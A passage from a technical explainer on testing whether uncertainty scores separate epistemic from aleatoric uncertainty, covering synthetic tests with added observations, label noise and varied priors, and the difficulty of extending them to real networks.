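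4. Add independent observations at the existing training inputs, then in one region only. (Copied rows would not do, since they contain no new information.) Doubling the observations at all six inputs should halve the variance at 3, from 0.0099 to 0.0050, and leave the variance at 0 at 0.963. The nearest-neighbour distance changes at neither point, and the regression variance falls by nearly half at both. Data added in one region should reduce the score there much more than elsewhere, which is the control missing from the robot experiment.

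5. Compare inputs at the same distance from the training data, such as the points 0 and 4. With ℓ = 2, the posterior variance is 0.014 at 0 and 0.103 at 4, because 0 has examples on both sides.

6. Change the label noise and nothing else. The correct response is usually a small increase and not zero, because a noisy observation carries less information. Raising the noise variance from 0.01 to 1 raises the posterior variance at 3 from 0.01 to 0.50. If there are then 100 observations at each input instead of one, the posterior variance returns to exactly its old value. A good score should return as well, while a softmax score will stay uncertain if the noise makes the labels ambiguous.

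7. Repeat the tests under several priors, including some that don't resemble the method being tested. A score that does well only under its own assumptions is a measure of epistemic uncertainty for those problems alone.

The sixth test also shows that aleatoric and epistemic estimates sometimes should be correlated, although researchers often treat any such correlation as a defect. In the tasks of Wizgall and colleagues, the true posterior variance and the true noise had an average rank correlation of 0.42, so an estimator with a correlation of zero would have been wrong.

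### From synthetic data to real networks

A failure that follows from a score's formula will occur with any network. For example, the nearest-neighbour distance does not change when more observations are added at the same input. A synthetic test only illustrates such a failure, which can be derived from the formula alone.

Good results on one dataset carry over to another less reliably than poor results do. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated in Hoarau's sense on the two Gaussian classes, where its assumption of a straight boundary holds. On compressed CIFAR-10 images, it was the second worst of the methods for which the test was designed.

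Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, observed a similar loss with networks that label every pixel of an image. They created three-dimensional images of spheres and cubes, with blurred borders and simulated disagreement between annotators to represent ambiguity. On these images, the aleatoric measures followed the ambiguity and the epistemic measures did not, as the theory predicts. On lung scans annotated by four radiologists, however, the epistemic measures often followed the annotators' disagreement as well. As expected, the epistemic measures still detected shifted images on all the data sets. Kahl and colleagues conclude that a method needs evidence that it separates the two kinds of uncertainty on real data before anyone relies on it.

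These tests are hard to extend to real networks for three reasons. First, no one can write down the prior that produced the labels of photographs, so there is no exact posterior to compare with. Second, the last-layer features change each time a network is retrained, whereas the running example keeps them fixed. Third, the largest benchmark covers regression with small networks of at most four residual blocks, so it does not test the softmax scores.

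Parts of the procedure work without a known posterior. A researcher can remove most of the examples of one kind of image, relabel a known fraction at random, or match OOD images to familiar ones on feature distance. The researcher can then keep the feature extractor frozen and check whether the score moves in the right direction. The correct size of the change is unknown unless repeated human labels allow an estimate of regret.
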